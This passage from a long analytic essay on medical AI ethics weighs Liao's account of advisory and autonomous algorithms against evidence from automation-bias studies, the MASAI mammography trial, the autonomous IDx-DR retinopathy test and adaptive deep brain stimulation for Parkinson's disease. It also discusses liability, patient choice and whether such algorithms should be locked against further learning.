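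A defender of Liao can point out that people also mislead doctors. In another experiment that Sánchez reports, researchers gave doctors the same incorrect advice, attributed either to an AI system or to a human expert, and it reduced their accuracy by a similar amount. We don't conclude that a doctor who takes a colleague's bad advice has lost control of the decision. The comparison is fair and suggests that the weakness lies in how doctors use any advice, though an algorithm's mistakes still spread further than one colleague's.

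### When the algorithm is rarely wrong

Studies with more realistic error rates give less alarming results. In the randomised trial reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists diagnosed samples of lung tissue with and without an algorithm. The algorithm was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted observations, and in 93 of those 120 the pathologist's diagnosis matched the error. Only 12 of the 93 answers had changed from right to wrong, because in the other 81 the pathologist had also been wrong without the algorithm. The 93 matches are therefore a misleading measure of how often pathologists deferred to the algorithm.

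Twelve in 5,264 is a tiny share, but the wrong figure for judging whether the pathologists could reject bad advice. Of the 120 observations in which the algorithm was wrong, they can have started with a correct answer in at most 39 (the 12 in which they changed their answer and the 27 in which they did not follow the error). So when the algorithm wrongly contradicted a correct answer, they gave up that answer at least three times in ten. Some of those changes may be chance, since a pathologist who examines the same tissue twice does not always reach the same diagnosis. Even so, automation bias seems to have done little damage mainly because the algorithm was rarely wrong, and much less because the pathologists caught its mistakes.

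*Artificial Intelligence and the Ethical Foundations of Cardiothoracic Surgery* (Leivaditis, Mulita and colleagues, 2026) summarises a study by Wang and colleagues that found a similar mixture. Forty clinicians assessed 200 knee cases for ligament injury, and the algorithm raised their average accuracy from 87.2% to 96.4%. That reduced the errors in every 100 assessments from about 13 to fewer than four. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the remaining errors, or fewer than two in every 100 assessments. Wang and colleagues estimated that hiding the outputs most likely to mislead could cut automation bias by 41.7%.

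Doctors would do better if they could tell which AI outputs to doubt. Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025) argue in *Autonomy by Design* that AI systems usually don't help them do this. A radiologist who sees that a patient isn't holding their breath during an MRI scan knows that the image will be unreliable. An AI system typically gives no comparable sign when a case is unlike those it was trained on, so the doctor, though free to reject any output, has little besides the system's general accuracy to help her decide which to reject.

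*AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased recommendations made clinicians less accurate, even when they came with visual explanations.

### Advice from language models

Language models give advice on a whole diagnosis in fluent prose, and doctors have made both kinds of mistake with them. Goh and colleagues randomly assigned 50 doctors to work through written cases using conventional resources, with or without GPT-4, an OpenAI model that newer ones have long since overtaken. According to Sánchez, the median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Goh and colleagues suggest that doctors may have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impressions, or written poor prompts, but they did not test either explanation.

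In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, which *AI Consilium* also cites, doctors did better with AI than with conventional resources, whether they consulted it before or after forming their own opinion. But doctors and AI together did not clearly do better than the AI alone.

A randomised trial tested the opposite mistake in 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI. Some received a language model's ordinary suggestions, and others received suggestions with serious errors planted in three of six cases. The doctors who saw the errors reasoned less accurately, although they could choose when to consult the model. Sánchez points out that the trial had no untrained doctors for comparison, so it shows that training did not prevent the harm, but not whether training reduced it. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*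 reports signs of overreliance in a setting closer to practice, where the AI offered suggestions while the doctor was still questioning the patient.

### Where the 6% figure comes from

In *AI Ethics 2.0* (July 2026), Liao and Blumenthal-Barby wrote that some clinicians are beginning to defer to algorithms, and that newer AI systems could speed this up because they are more persuasive and more closely integrated into clinical work. As evidence, they cited a systematic review that they said found that clinicians overrode their own correct decisions to follow flawed advice in 6% of cases.

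*Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy* attributes the figure to a single study of how a computerised diagnostic system affected clinicians' decisions. Liao and Blumenthal-Barby probably had in mind *Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2011), a much-cited review. If so, the study is at least 15 years old, and its computer system was very different from the software radiologists use today.

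A single percentage would not apply well to other settings in any case, because how often clinicians abandon a correct decision for bad advice depends on how often the advice is bad and how often they were right before seeing it. In the lung trial, this happened in 0.2% of all observations, but in at least 31% of those where it could have. Liao and Blumenthal-Barby's worry is reasonable, and the newer experiments support it better than the 6% figure does.

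### When overriding makes things worse

Doctors can reject good advice as well as follow bad advice. Suppose, for illustration, that an algorithm misreads 50 of 1,000 scans. Doctors who review its readings correct 40% of those errors, which leaves 30, but they also wrongly override 5% of the 950 correct readings, which adds about 48. The total is about 78 errors, so patients would have done better without the review.

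If the doctors wrongly overrode only 1% of the correct readings, they would add about ten errors, and the total would be about 40, down from 50. They would break even if they wrongly overrode about 2.1% (20 out of 950), because the errors they added would then equal the 20 they removed.

In general, if the algorithm is wrong in a share *e* of cases and doctors correct a share *c* of its errors, their review helps only while the share of correct readings that they wrongly override stays below *ce*/(1 − *e*). This limit becomes very strict as the algorithm improves:

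| Algorithm's errors per 1,000 scans | Errors doctors correct, at 40% | Highest tolerable rate of wrong overrides |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 80 | 10% |
| 50 | 20 | 2.1% |
| 10 | 4 | 0.4% |

Counting errors this way gives them all equal weight. A missed cancer is usually much worse than an unnecessary second appointment, and a hospital could reasonably accept 48 extra appointments to catch 20 cancers. The calculation also assumes that doctors will keep catching 40% of errors, but they would probably catch a smaller share as they came to trust the algorithm more.

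It still shows why doctors' freedom to decline advice does not by itself protect patients. Whether patients benefit depends on how well doctors use that freedom, and the only way to find out is to measure the results doctors get when they use the algorithm.

### What MASAI found

In the MASAI trial, radiologists working with an algorithm found 338 cancers among about 53,000 women (6.4 per 1,000), compared with 262 (5.0 per 1,000) in the group with standard double reading. False alarms were almost equal, at 772 and 765. The radiologists working with the algorithm did 44% fewer readings.

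Finding more cancers is not necessarily a benefit, because some would never have caused harm. A better sign of benefit is the number of interval cancers, which screening does not detect and which come to light before the next round or within two years. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, report 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other. The trial showed, as it was designed to, that the AI group did not do more than 20% worse, but the difference is too small to show that it did better. Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening caught, was 80.5% with the algorithm and 73.8% without it. Specificity, the share of healthy women whom radiologists correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups. Sánchez notes that none of the trial's analyses measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

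Radiologists who used the algorithm found fewer invasive lobular cancers than those who didn't, 31 against 40. This is a possible warning sign, though the difference could easily be due to chance. These tumours are often hard to see on a mammogram. Hernström and colleagues considered whether the algorithm tends to give them low scores, but an earlier study of past scans did not support this.

MASAI had no group in which the algorithm worked alone, so we cannot tell how much of the gain came from the radiologists' overrides. ScreenTrustCAD compared different software, working alone, with standard reading. According to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, the software detected about as many cancers as standard reading, at a ratio of 0.98.

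### The control problem

John Zerilli and colleagues draw a stricter conclusion from older research on pilots, drivers and plant operators. They build on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation", which pointed out that if a machine takes over a task because people do it badly, the person left to supervise it has an impossible job. People also cannot watch attentively for rare faults for more than about half an hour, and they lose skills they no longer practise.

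Zerilli and colleagues worry most that as a machine becomes more reliable, its supervisor will begin to treat it as infallible and stop checking it. They call this the control problem, and they hold that it affects experts as much as novices and that training does little to prevent it. A more reliable machine is therefore not always safer. The danger is greatest when a tool is right often enough to win people's trust but still makes serious mistakes, because people watch a visibly poor tool closely and a nearly perfect one hardly needs watching.

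Zerilli and colleagues conclude that, outside special circumstances, nobody should use algorithmic tools for high-stakes decisions unless the tools are significantly better than humans. One exception is a weaker tool that adds information people cannot gather themselves, provided that its users still make the decision. Zerilli and colleagues also recommend splitting a task so that people and machines each do the parts they do best. People should then mostly leave the machine's part alone because, as the worked example shows, a doctor reviewing a very accurate algorithm has to be almost faultless to improve on it.

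There is some evidence of fading skills in medicine too. Sánchez describes a study of 19 experienced doctors in Poland who perform colonoscopies, examinations of the bowel with a camera. They found growths that can turn into cancer in 28.4% of colonoscopies in the three months before their clinics introduced AI, and in 22.4% of those they did without AI in the three months after. A change in the mix of patients could also explain the drop, so the evidence is only preliminary. If the finding holds up, doctors will find it harder to override an algorithm the longer they work with one.

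The MASAI trial fits the general rule poorly, because screening improved even though no result suggests that breast-screening algorithms were much better than radiologists when the trial began. Applied strictly, the rule would have kept a useful tool out of the clinic. Zerilli and colleagues could reply that MASAI divided the work as they recommend, with the algorithm sorting examinations and the radiologists deciding on recall. That is partly true, but the algorithm also marked suspicious areas on images that a radiologist was reading, which is the kind of shared task they worry about. Their rule seems best as a default for tools that nobody has tested with the people who will use them. A good trial of doctor and algorithm together can justify an exception.

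### Judging a system by its actual influence

Leivaditis and colleagues, writing about heart and chest surgery, draw a different line from Liao's, between decision support and what they call "effective decision influence". An algorithm provides support if it organises information or estimates risks but leaves the clinician's own assessment, and the options under consideration, substantially unchanged. It has effective decision influence if its output materially shapes which options clinicians consider, how they rank them, whether they regard a patient as eligible, or what they finally choose. The distinction depends on the algorithm's influence in practice, whatever its formal role. An advisory system can have a great deal of influence if clinicians routinely defer to it, if it determines access to treatment, or if the hospital makes it difficult to depart from its advice. European law raises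 a similar question about when a credit score already amounts to a decision.

Under this proposal, scrutiny should increase with an algorithm's influence and with how hard its consequences are to reverse. The proposal fits the experiments better than Liao's four types do, because those types label the software itself, and the same software can influence readers differently. The aneurysm software left the ratings of very experienced readers unchanged, so for them it was close to mere support, but it strongly influenced novices.

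The drawback is that influence is hard to observe. A high rate of agreement between doctors and an algorithm does not prove deference. In the lung trial, most of the pathologists who matched the algorithm's errors had also made errors without it. To measure influence, a hospital would have to record what doctors think before they see the output, or have them read some cases without it. Sánchez suggests evaluating override rates and regular checks of unassisted performance as safety indicators, though nobody has shown that they work. A regulator also has to classify a system before anyone uses it, when its influence is still unknown. Leivaditis and colleagues acknowledge that their framework has not been tested in practice.

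### What remains of the exemption

Liao's premise holds up best for the marks in MASAI. A radiologist who has read the images can quickly check a circled area by looking at it again, and she knows enough to disagree. Even if she is at fault for deferring to a wrong mark, the algorithm still needs special scrutiny, because a developer who sells advice to busy doctors can foresee that some will follow it when it is wrong, and can test how often. Under Liao's own theory, patients have a right not to face undue risks of harm, and the patient faces the same risk whether the radiologist or the algorithm made the mistake.

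The premise does not apply to the score. In MASAI the score also determined how many radiologists read each scan, and because of it almost 49,000 women had one reader instead of two. In this role the software was an autonomous algorithm, because its output took effect without a human deciding on the individual case. The single reader could still send a case to the joint meeting, but only if she doubted her own reading, and a low score gave her a reason not to doubt it.

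A radiology assistant can therefore advise and decide within the same reading, but Liao's table can place it in only one category. Since he describes advising and deciding as ends of a spectrum, he could accommodate this by granting the exemption to particular uses instead of a whole type of algorithm. A use would qualify if doctors form their own view first, can check the output easily, and have shown in a trial that they catch enough of the algorithm's mistakes. When the algorithm sorts scans, it should face the test Liao would apply to any algorithm that decides. The MASAI trial did much of that testing by counting the cancers that appeared later.

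Patients could decline only the trial as a whole. The invitation letter told women about MASAI, and 172 of roughly 106,000 opted out when they came for screening. Those who took part did not know whether an algorithm had scored their images, so only the 16 radiologists could disagree with the algorithm on their behalf.

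## An algorithm that diagnoses eye disease without a doctor

In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, which examines photographs of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, for damage from diabetes. No human reads the photographs, whereas every mammogram in MASAI had at least one human reader. IDx-DR was the first autonomous diagnostic AI that the FDA authorised in any field of medicine. Its maker, now called Digital Diagnostics, sells it as LumineticsCore.

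Diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes, is the main cause of blindness among working-age Americans. It often has no symptoms in its early stages, when treatment works best, so doctors advise people with diabetes to have regular eye examinations. Fewer than half of American patients follow this advice, according to *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018).

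### From the camera to the referral

The test takes place in an ordinary primary care clinic:

1. A member of staff photographs each eye twice with one particular model of camera. The operators in the trial had never photographed an eye before and had four hours of training.
2. One algorithm checks whether the photographs are good enough. After three failed attempts, the operator widens the patient's pupils with eye drops and tries up to three more times.
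3. A second algorithm, on the company's servers, looks for signs of disease. In less than a minute, according to Digital Diagnostics' *LumineticsCore*, the clinic has a result.
4. The result is one of three: more than mild retinopathy detected, refer to an eye care professional; not detected, test again in 12 months; or insufficient image quality.
5. A physician should review the result and advise the patient. The FDA's warnings, which Innolitics' *IDx-DR* reproduces, tell clinics to refer patients with a positive result, and to retest or refer those with no result.

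People are involved from the start, but the operator only judges whether to try again, and a primary care physician usually lacks the training to read a retina. The first person who can check the diagnosis is the eye specialist, who sees only referred patients. The specialist will correct a false positive at the next appointment, but a false negative can go uncorrected for a year. In practice a positive result works much like advice to a specialist, so Liao's worry about harm that nobody can stop applies mainly to negative results.

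### The 2018 trial

In 2017, Abràmoff and colleagues enrolled 900 adults at 10 primary care sites who had diabetes but no previous diagnosis of retinopathy. After the clinic's operator had finished, a certified photographer took wider, three-dimensional photographs and a scan of the retina's layers. Three experienced readers at a specialist centre in Wisconsin then graded these images without knowing the software's result. The company paid for the trial, and the FDA advised on its design.

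The researchers could compare the two results for 819 people:

| | Disease, according to the reading centre | No disease or only mild disease |
|---|---|---|
| **Software detected disease** | 173 | 65 |
| **Software did not detect disease** | 25 | 556 |

After a planned statistical adjustment, sensitivity was 87.2% and specificity 90.7%, both above their preset thresholds of 85% and 82.5%. The true sensitivity could still be below 85%, since the margin of error ran from 81.8% to 91.2%. The formal test only had to rule out a sensitivity under 75%. If the software had been wrong about all 40 people whose images the centre could not grade, sensitivity would have been 80.7%.

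Most of the people the software missed had less advanced disease. It flagged all 16 participants with the most severe form of retinopathy. When the researchers also counted swelling that only the retinal scan revealed, 51 people had disease that threatened their sight, and the software missed four of them.

Doctors also miss disease. Abràmoff and colleagues cite three earlier studies in which ophthalmologists who looked into patients' eyes detected 33%, 34% and 73% of cases on the same grading scale. The comparison is rough because those studies involved different patients, but it gives little reason to think that a doctor's examination would have caught more of the 25 cases.

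A nearly identical version of the software had reached a sensitivity of 97% on a set of laboratory images. Sensitivity was lower in the clinics partly because novices took the photographs and partly because the reference standard was stricter. A regulator that relied on the laboratory result would have expected the software to miss about 3% of cases, but it missed about 13% in the trial.

### What the absent doctor would have noticed

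An eye specialist who looks for retinopathy also sees signs of other diseases, but the software's makers designed it to detect only retinopathy. It was working as designed when it did not flag six of the 11 people in the trial who had an enlarged hollow in the optic nerve, a possible sign of glaucoma. It also did not flag 13 of the 26 with deposits or wasting of the kind that can accompany macular degeneration. Abràmoff and colleagues estimate that about two of the 819 people might have had glaucoma and not been referred.

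The FDA responded by requiring the label to warn that the test does not screen for other diseases and that people with diabetes should still see an eye care provider about glaucoma. This remedy is weak because it depends on visits that more than half of patients already miss.

The FDA placed the test in its middle risk class, which also contains radiology software that only measures features of an image. The extra scrutiny came from the requirements on the company. It had to test the whole procedure under the expected conditions of use, measure how much the output varied with the operator and the camera, and prove that its training programme worked. It also had to define in advance how large a software change would require a new application.

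For the trial, an outside firm locked the system and denied the company access to it until the final data were in. In a separate study, operators tested 24 people ten times each, and only one of the 235 usable results differed from the others for the same person.

This fits the reading of "distinct scrutiny" as a different set of questions. However, the FDA recorded that the application contained no specific information about patients' perspectives. Liao's theory would add that subject, since one of Liao's worries is that an algorithm may go against people's preferences.

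### What use in practice has shown

Adoption has been slow. *Artificial Intelligence in Diabetic Retinopathy and Diabetic Macular Edema*, a review from December 2025, reports that fewer than 5% of American patients with diabetes had any AI-based screening between 2019 and 2023, although insurers had a billing code for it from 2021. The company says more than 1,000 clinics have used its system.

The newest study of the autonomous test in ordinary care examines which patients reach a specialist. Leong, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening at primary care*, compared 3,352 patients whom primary care providers had referred to the Wilmer Eye Institute in Baltimore with 393 whom clinics referred after the AI test. African Americans made up 64.9% of the AI group and 44.4% of the other. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *AI-Assisted Diagnostic Tool Shown to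 Reduce Eye Care Disparities* (2026) presents these figures as a higher chance of referral for African American patients. But they appear to be shares of each referred group, which would also differ if the clinics with the tool had more African American patients. The association remained after Leong and colleagues adjusted for social and clinical differences, but they call the analysis exploratory. Abràmoff, a co-author, is an investor in and director of the company.

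The randomised ACCESS trial provides stronger evidence. According to *The AI-Augmented Ophthalmologist for chronic ocular diseases* (2026), the trial offered some young people with diabetes an autonomous AI eye examination during a routine visit and gave the others an ordinary referral and education. Everyone in the first group completed an eye examination, compared with 22% of the second. Of those with an abnormal AI result, 64% then saw an eye care provider.

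That is a large gain, but more than a third of the young people with abnormal results did not see the specialist who could confirm them. Much of the benefit seems to come from the immediate answer. In a Rwandan trial that also used AI, 51.5% of patients attended their referral when they learned of it at once, compared with 39.6% when they had to wait for a human grader. Neither trial followed people long enough to show whether they kept more of their sight, and Alvin Liu, who led the Hopkins study, says that study also leaves the question open.

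### Who answers for a wrong result

The company has accepted liability, which is unusual for medical software. *Lessons Learned About Autonomous AI*, by Abramoff, Tobey and Char, defines an autonomous system as one that makes clinical decisions without human oversight and whose creator assumes medical liability. *Introducing Artificial Intelligence Training in Medical Education* reported in 2019 that a newly launched autonomous system for detecting retinopathy carried malpractice insurance. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* (2026) calls the manufacturer's contractual liability "an innovative but exceptional arrangement".

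*Defining medical liability when artificial intelligence is applied on diagnostic algorithms* summarises Abràmoff's position that the creator should answer for harm only if the clinic used the product properly and for its approved purpose, and that the clinic should answer for proper use. When software only assists, clinicians who can evaluate its output independently remain liable. The American Medical Association also wants developers of autonomous systems to take on liability and insure themselves, according to *Current status and practical considerations of artificial intelligence use in screening*.

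This division follows Liao's distinction closely, because it holds the person who could have checked the result responsible for it. It also helps meet Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition, which requires someone to understand the system and accept that others may hold them responsible for it. A company that expects to pay for mistakes has a reason to find them before it sells the product.

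Saenz, Harned and colleagues (2023), in *Autonomous AI systems in the face of liability, regulations and costs*, point out that developers can negotiate a cap on their total liability to a hospital, and that the law will become truly clear only when courts decide cases. *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare* (2026) still describes the law as uncertain.

A patient whose glaucoma went unnoticed has a weak claim against the company, because the software gave a correct result about retinopathy, as it was sold to do. The clinic may be at fault if it left out the warning. A patient with retinopathy who got an all-clear has a better claim, but the company could reply that a test with a published sensitivity of 87% performed as described. If that reply succeeded, "accepting liability" would cover defects in the product but not its ordinary errors, which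 most patients should worry about more.

### Whether the patient can choose a doctor

Patients can decline the test and ask for an ordinary referral to an eye specialist. At Johns Hopkins, those with a positive result could go to a specialist of their choice. Because the disease develops slowly, a patient who is uneasy about an all-clear can book an examination before much harm is done, whereas a patient under anaesthetic cannot seek a second opinion before a robot surgeon acts.

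The FDA's conditions do not require clinics to offer a doctor as an alternative, however, and many people have little access to one. Abramoff and colleagues estimate that 0.02% of Americans are ophthalmologists or optometrists who can do this work. Distance and cost cannot fully explain missed examinations. *Patient acceptance of AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening in primary care* reports that 36% of people with type 2 diabetes in Denmark had not attended screening within their recommended interval in 2023.

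On Liao's theory, patients have a right to health care and a right to decide whether to use a health application. A clinic can respect both by offering the test and keeping referral to a specialist available. Informing patients is harder, because they can make use of the referral only if someone explains that the test gives an all-clear to about one in eight people who have the disease it looks for, and that it does not check for glaucoma.

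### Fix the algorithm or fix its surroundings

Liao recommends locking as a safeguard for algorithms like this one. A locked algorithm always gives the same output for the same input until somebody replaces it. An adaptive algorithm keeps learning in use, so its output for the same input can change.

The alternative to locking an algorithm is to let it adapt but hold its surroundings fixed, as with the robot surgeon limited to a few tasks. Because living bodies change constantly, Liao prefers locking, at least in the near term, wherever his concerns about control, basic health or bodily integrity apply. Those concerns apply to all of his four types except algorithms that advise from outside the body. He presents this preference as a presumption that other considerations could outweigh.

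His reason for preferring locking is awkward. If the body keeps changing, a locked algorithm will keep receiving inputs that its developers never tested, and its fixed responses may be wrong. An adaptive algorithm might adapt to them. A better argument for locking is that it keeps the evidence valid. The trial of IDx-DR measured one version of the software. If the software had kept learning after the trial, the 87% figure would have described an earlier version.

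The eye test also suggests that keeping an algorithm's surroundings constant is easier than Liao expects when the algorithm works outside the body. The company specified the camera and the views of the eye, excluded people with a previous diagnosis, and made the software reject poor photographs. Patients' eyes still varied, and 23.6% of participants needed eye drops, but these controls kept most of the variation from reaching the diagnostic algorithm.

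The eCFR defines this class of device as one with an "adaptive algorithm", although the version the FDA authorised was locked. The FDA presumably meant an algorithm that had learned from data.

### Staggered learning and change control plans

A locked algorithm cannot learn from its mistakes, so Liao proposes staggered learning. The algorithm may keep learning new links between inputs and outputs, but it does not apply them. Developers check what it has learned and then build it into a new locked version.

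The FDA has its own arrangement, the predetermined change control plan. Manufacturers must generally file a new submission before they make a significant change to a device. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) allows them to submit a plan with the original application. The plan should describe the changes they intend to make, how they will develop, validate and introduce them, and the likely effects. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without filing a new submission for each one. The guidance also explains which changes still need a new submission (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

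| | Staggered learning | Change control plan | New submission |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What may change** | Whatever the algorithm has learned | Only what the plan describes | Any change the manufacturer proposes |
| **Who checks the new version** | Liao does not say | The manufacturer, by methods the FDA has reviewed | The manufacturer, then the FDA |
| **What the regulator sees** | Liao does not say | The plan, before the changes exist | Evidence on the changed device |

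Both arrangements require a check after an algorithm learns and before the updated version is used. The FDA's is clearer about who does the checking and limits the changes in advance, while Liao's would allow any change that passes. The weakness of the FDA's arrangement is that the regulator approves changes before anyone has made them. This works well for a planned extension to a second camera, but poorly for a model whose developers cannot say how more data will change it.

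IDx-DR has changed by the slower route of seeking new clearance. In 2021 the FDA cleared, without new clinical data, a version that mostly improved the interface, according to Innolitics. The company validated the modified algorithm in a later version, 2.3, on an existing set of images. Clearance took 269 days, and the 510k Database lists no authorised change control plan for that version. A further version uses a cheaper handheld camera that takes one picture of each eye. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes a new preregistered study of this version at eight primary care sites in 2023.

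The sequence resembles staggered learning, with a regulator at each step, but the checks can differ greatly. Testing on new patients at eight sites is much better than testing on old images, especially if a company reuses the same images for each new version and gradually fits its software to them. Liao's requirement that developers verify what an algorithm has learned would be stronger if it included testing on fresh data.

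### Whether deep learning grasps only surface features

Liao bases his case for locking on the claim that deep learning systems, which are networks with many layers, pick up superficial associations and miss causes and real features of the world. His main evidence is that researchers made an algorithm classify a car as a dog by changing one pixel, and that similar attacks work on medical images.

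The claim that AI systems learn only surface patterns is out of date as a general description. Current systems write complex software and prove new theorems, which would be hard to explain if the claim were true. But a program that classifies one kind of photograph does not have those abilities, so the claim needs checking for each medical system.

IDx-DR, which predates Liao's work, is a partial counterexample. Its developers trained separate detectors for the signs that clinicians look for, such as tiny bulges in blood vessels, bleeding and fatty deposits, rather than letting a network find any pattern that separated sick eyes from healthy ones. Another algorithm combines the findings. Abràmoff and colleagues cite evidence that this design makes the software more robust to small changes in an image. Even so, its specificity was lower in people under 65, probably because the inner surface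 of a younger retina is shiny and the software can mistake the reflection for fatty deposits.

Liao's conclusion can hold without the premise. Locking a system that has only superficial knowledge does not deepen that knowledge. The reason to lock a system is that nobody can be sure what it will learn next or which of its old abilities will suffer, and that applies to a sophisticated learner at least as much as to a crude one.

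### The same error on every patient

Liao's argument began from the worry that an algorithm may act without our being able to stop it. Locking addresses a different problem, that the algorithm may change after we have tested it. Locking helps people exercise control before deployment, because they know what they are deploying. But it does not enable anyone to reject a wrong all-clear, since no one trained to do so looks at the photograph.

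Locking can also make errors more persistent. The FDA considered the risk from missed cases acceptable partly because retinopathy develops slowly and later tests could still find it. Suppose the software misses 12.6% of cases, as it did in the trial (25 of 198). If errors on repeat tests were independent, two tests in a row would miss only 1.6% of cases. If every miss were caused by some lasting feature of the patient's eye, a second test would miss the same patients, and the figure would stay at 12.6%.

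The truth is probably somewhere in between. In the repeatability study, each person's usable tests all agreed for 23 of the 24 people, which suggests that pure chance plays a small part. The FDA's argument holds up mostly because the disease progresses, and the trial found the software much better at detecting advanced cases. A patient may therefore get the right answer only after the damage has grown.

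The same fault would also recur in every clinic that used the algorithm, whereas different doctors make different mistakes. Because a locked algorithm errs consistently, investigators can reproduce an error, trace it and correct it everywhere at once. But somebody has to discover the error first, and in the clinic's routine nobody has a reason to re-examine patients the algorithm has cleared.

The obvious remedy is to have eye specialists read a random sample of the photographs that the software marked as clear. A company could begin with a large sample and reduce it as results came in, much as Utah withdraws doctors' supervision in stages from AI that prescribes medicine. Sampling would give the people responsible for the software a way to learn that it was failing and grounds to stop using it, but it would not protect patients whose photographs were not sampled.

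## Inside the body: a brain stimulator that adjusts itself

In February 2025 the FDA approved software that lets a brain implant change its own output from moment to moment. The implant treats Parkinson's disease, a brain disorder that causes tremor, stiffness and slow movement. Its maker, Medtronic (2025), called this the largest commercial launch of brain-computer interface technology so far. Liao's first example of algorithms that decide from inside the body was the next generation of these interfaces. The stimulator acts on a patient's brain all day, whereas the eye test gives her one result a year, which she can take to a specialist.

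### How the loop works

Most patients take the drug levodopa, but within two years its effect can start to wear off between doses. Symptoms return during these "off" periods, while too much treatment can cause involuntary movements, called dyskinesia. When drugs no longer control the symptoms, a surgeon can place thin electrodes deep in the brain and connect them to a battery-powered stimulator, usually in the chest. Conventional deep brain stimulation delivers a constant current, whether the patient is asleep, has just taken a pill or is waiting for the next one.

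The adaptive version works as a loop:

1. The implanted electrode records the combined electrical activity of the nerve cells around it.
2. The software measures the strength of a rhythm between 8 and 30 cycles per second. This rhythm tends to be stronger when symptoms are worse, and both levodopa and stimulation weaken it.
3. The software compares the strength with one or two thresholds.
4. It raises, lowers or holds the current, and the loop starts again.

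*Sensing data and methodology from the Adaptive DBS Algorithm for Personalized Therapy* (Stanslaski, Summers and colleagues, 2024) describes two modes for adjusting the current. With a single threshold, the current rises to its upper limit when the signal is above the threshold and falls to its lower limit when the signal is below it, taking a quarter of a second either way. With two thresholds, the current holds steady while the signal is between them, rises over about two and a half minutes when the signal is above the upper one, and falls over about five minutes when it is below the lower one. No one approves these changes, and the single-threshold mode makes them too quickly for anyone to do so.

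### What the clinician sets and what the patient can change

The clinician chooses the rhythm to follow, the thresholds, the speed of adjustment and the upper and lower limits of the current. According to the FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data (SSED)* (2025), the limits must reflect safe levels for the particular patient. In the trial behind the approval, they averaged 2.1 and 3.0 milliamps in the two-threshold mode, so the software could vary the current by less than one milliamp on average. The lower limit matters too, because earlier studies let the software cut the current to zero, and in at least one of them symptoms sometimes returned.

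The patient can use a handset to pause the adaptive mode, which returns her to a constant current her clinician programmed. She may also be able to adjust the stimulation within options her doctor has allowed, or turn it off, as Medtronic explains for an older handset. She cannot change the limits or the thresholds. The FDA's conditions rule out the implant for anyone who cannot operate the handset and has nobody to help, so the ability to intervene is a condition of getting the device.

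### The ADAPT-PD trial

ADAPT-PD enrolled 85 people at ten centres in the United States, Canada, the Netherlands and France. All of them already had the implant and were stable on constant stimulation. They spent about a month on constant stimulation, and clinicians then took up to two months to adjust the adaptive settings. Participants then spent a month in each adaptive mode that suited them, in random order and without knowing which mode it was. Twenty-five people left before that stage, 12 of them because the implant could not pick up a usable signal or the clinicians could not set up the adaptive mode.

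Patients kept diaries in half-hour steps. The main measure was good time, when the drugs and stimulation were controlling symptoms without troublesome dyskinesia. The trial's goal was for at least half of the patients in each mode to lose no more than two hours of good time a day compared with constant stimulation. The main analysis covered the 45 patients who reached the last stage with the standard electrode set-up:

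| | Single threshold | Two thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Patients evaluated | 35 | 40 |
| Share who met the goal | 79% | 91% |
| Share who met it, counting those who had tried the mode and found it unacceptable | 64% | 79% |
| Average change in good time per day | +0.6 hours | +1.3 hours |
| Preferred it to constant stimulation | 22 of 33 | 28 of 40 |
| Preferred constant stimulation | 7 of 33 | 4 of 40 |

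*Long-Term Personalized Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson Disease* (2025), the published report of the trial, concludes that the treatment was tolerable, effective and safe. The FDA approved it but had reservations about the evidence. The trial had first allowed a loss of up to one standard deviation, a measure of how much the results vary, and the FDA objected that this made the target depend on the results. The two-hour limit replaced it after the fact, so the FDA treated the percentages as descriptive. Two hours is also a generous limit, since the FDA counts a gain of one hour a day as clinically significant. Patients always received constant stimulation first and knew when they had switched to adaptive stimulation. The FDA therefore drew no definite conclusion about whether adaptive stimulation works better.

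Medtronic's *BrainSense™ and Adaptive DBS (aDBS)* says that the company cannot claim superiority, but reports that 98% of patients preferred adaptive stimulation. That figure refers to the 44 of 45 patients who chose to stay on it after the evaluation. When asked directly, about 70% preferred it, and the people who had found both modes unacceptable had already left. Quality-of-life scores barely changed over the following year. Many suitable patients probably do about as well or somewhat better with adaptive stimulation, and like it.

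Clinicians attributed side effects to the stimulation in 39 of 70 patients (56%) during set-up and in 17 of 60 (28%) during the evaluation, mostly worse Parkinson's symptoms or dyskinesia. Before the adaptive mode began, they did so in four of 85. That comparison puts the adaptive mode at a disadvantage, because those patients had settled on constant settings that suited them and any reprogramming causes temporary problems. Reprogramming, changing mode or pausing resolved most of the side effects. In the trial's optional extension, one patient had serious events related to the device, a fall and a spinal fracture.

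The FDA also took the patients' preferences into account, as it could not do with the eye test.

### Basic health and bodily integrity

Liao raises two additional concerns about algorithms inside the body, basic health and bodily integrity. He argues that both are human rights because each is a fundamental condition.

People need the fundamental capacities to pursue a good life, and those capacities depend on a body that functions adequately. Thinking, for example, needs a working nervous system, which needs circulation and breathing. Basic health is therefore a fundamental condition, and people have a right to it. Liao concludes that they also have a right not to have a health algorithm put their basic health at undue risk.

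Bodily integrity is also a fundamental condition, because nobody could pursue a good life without control over their own body.

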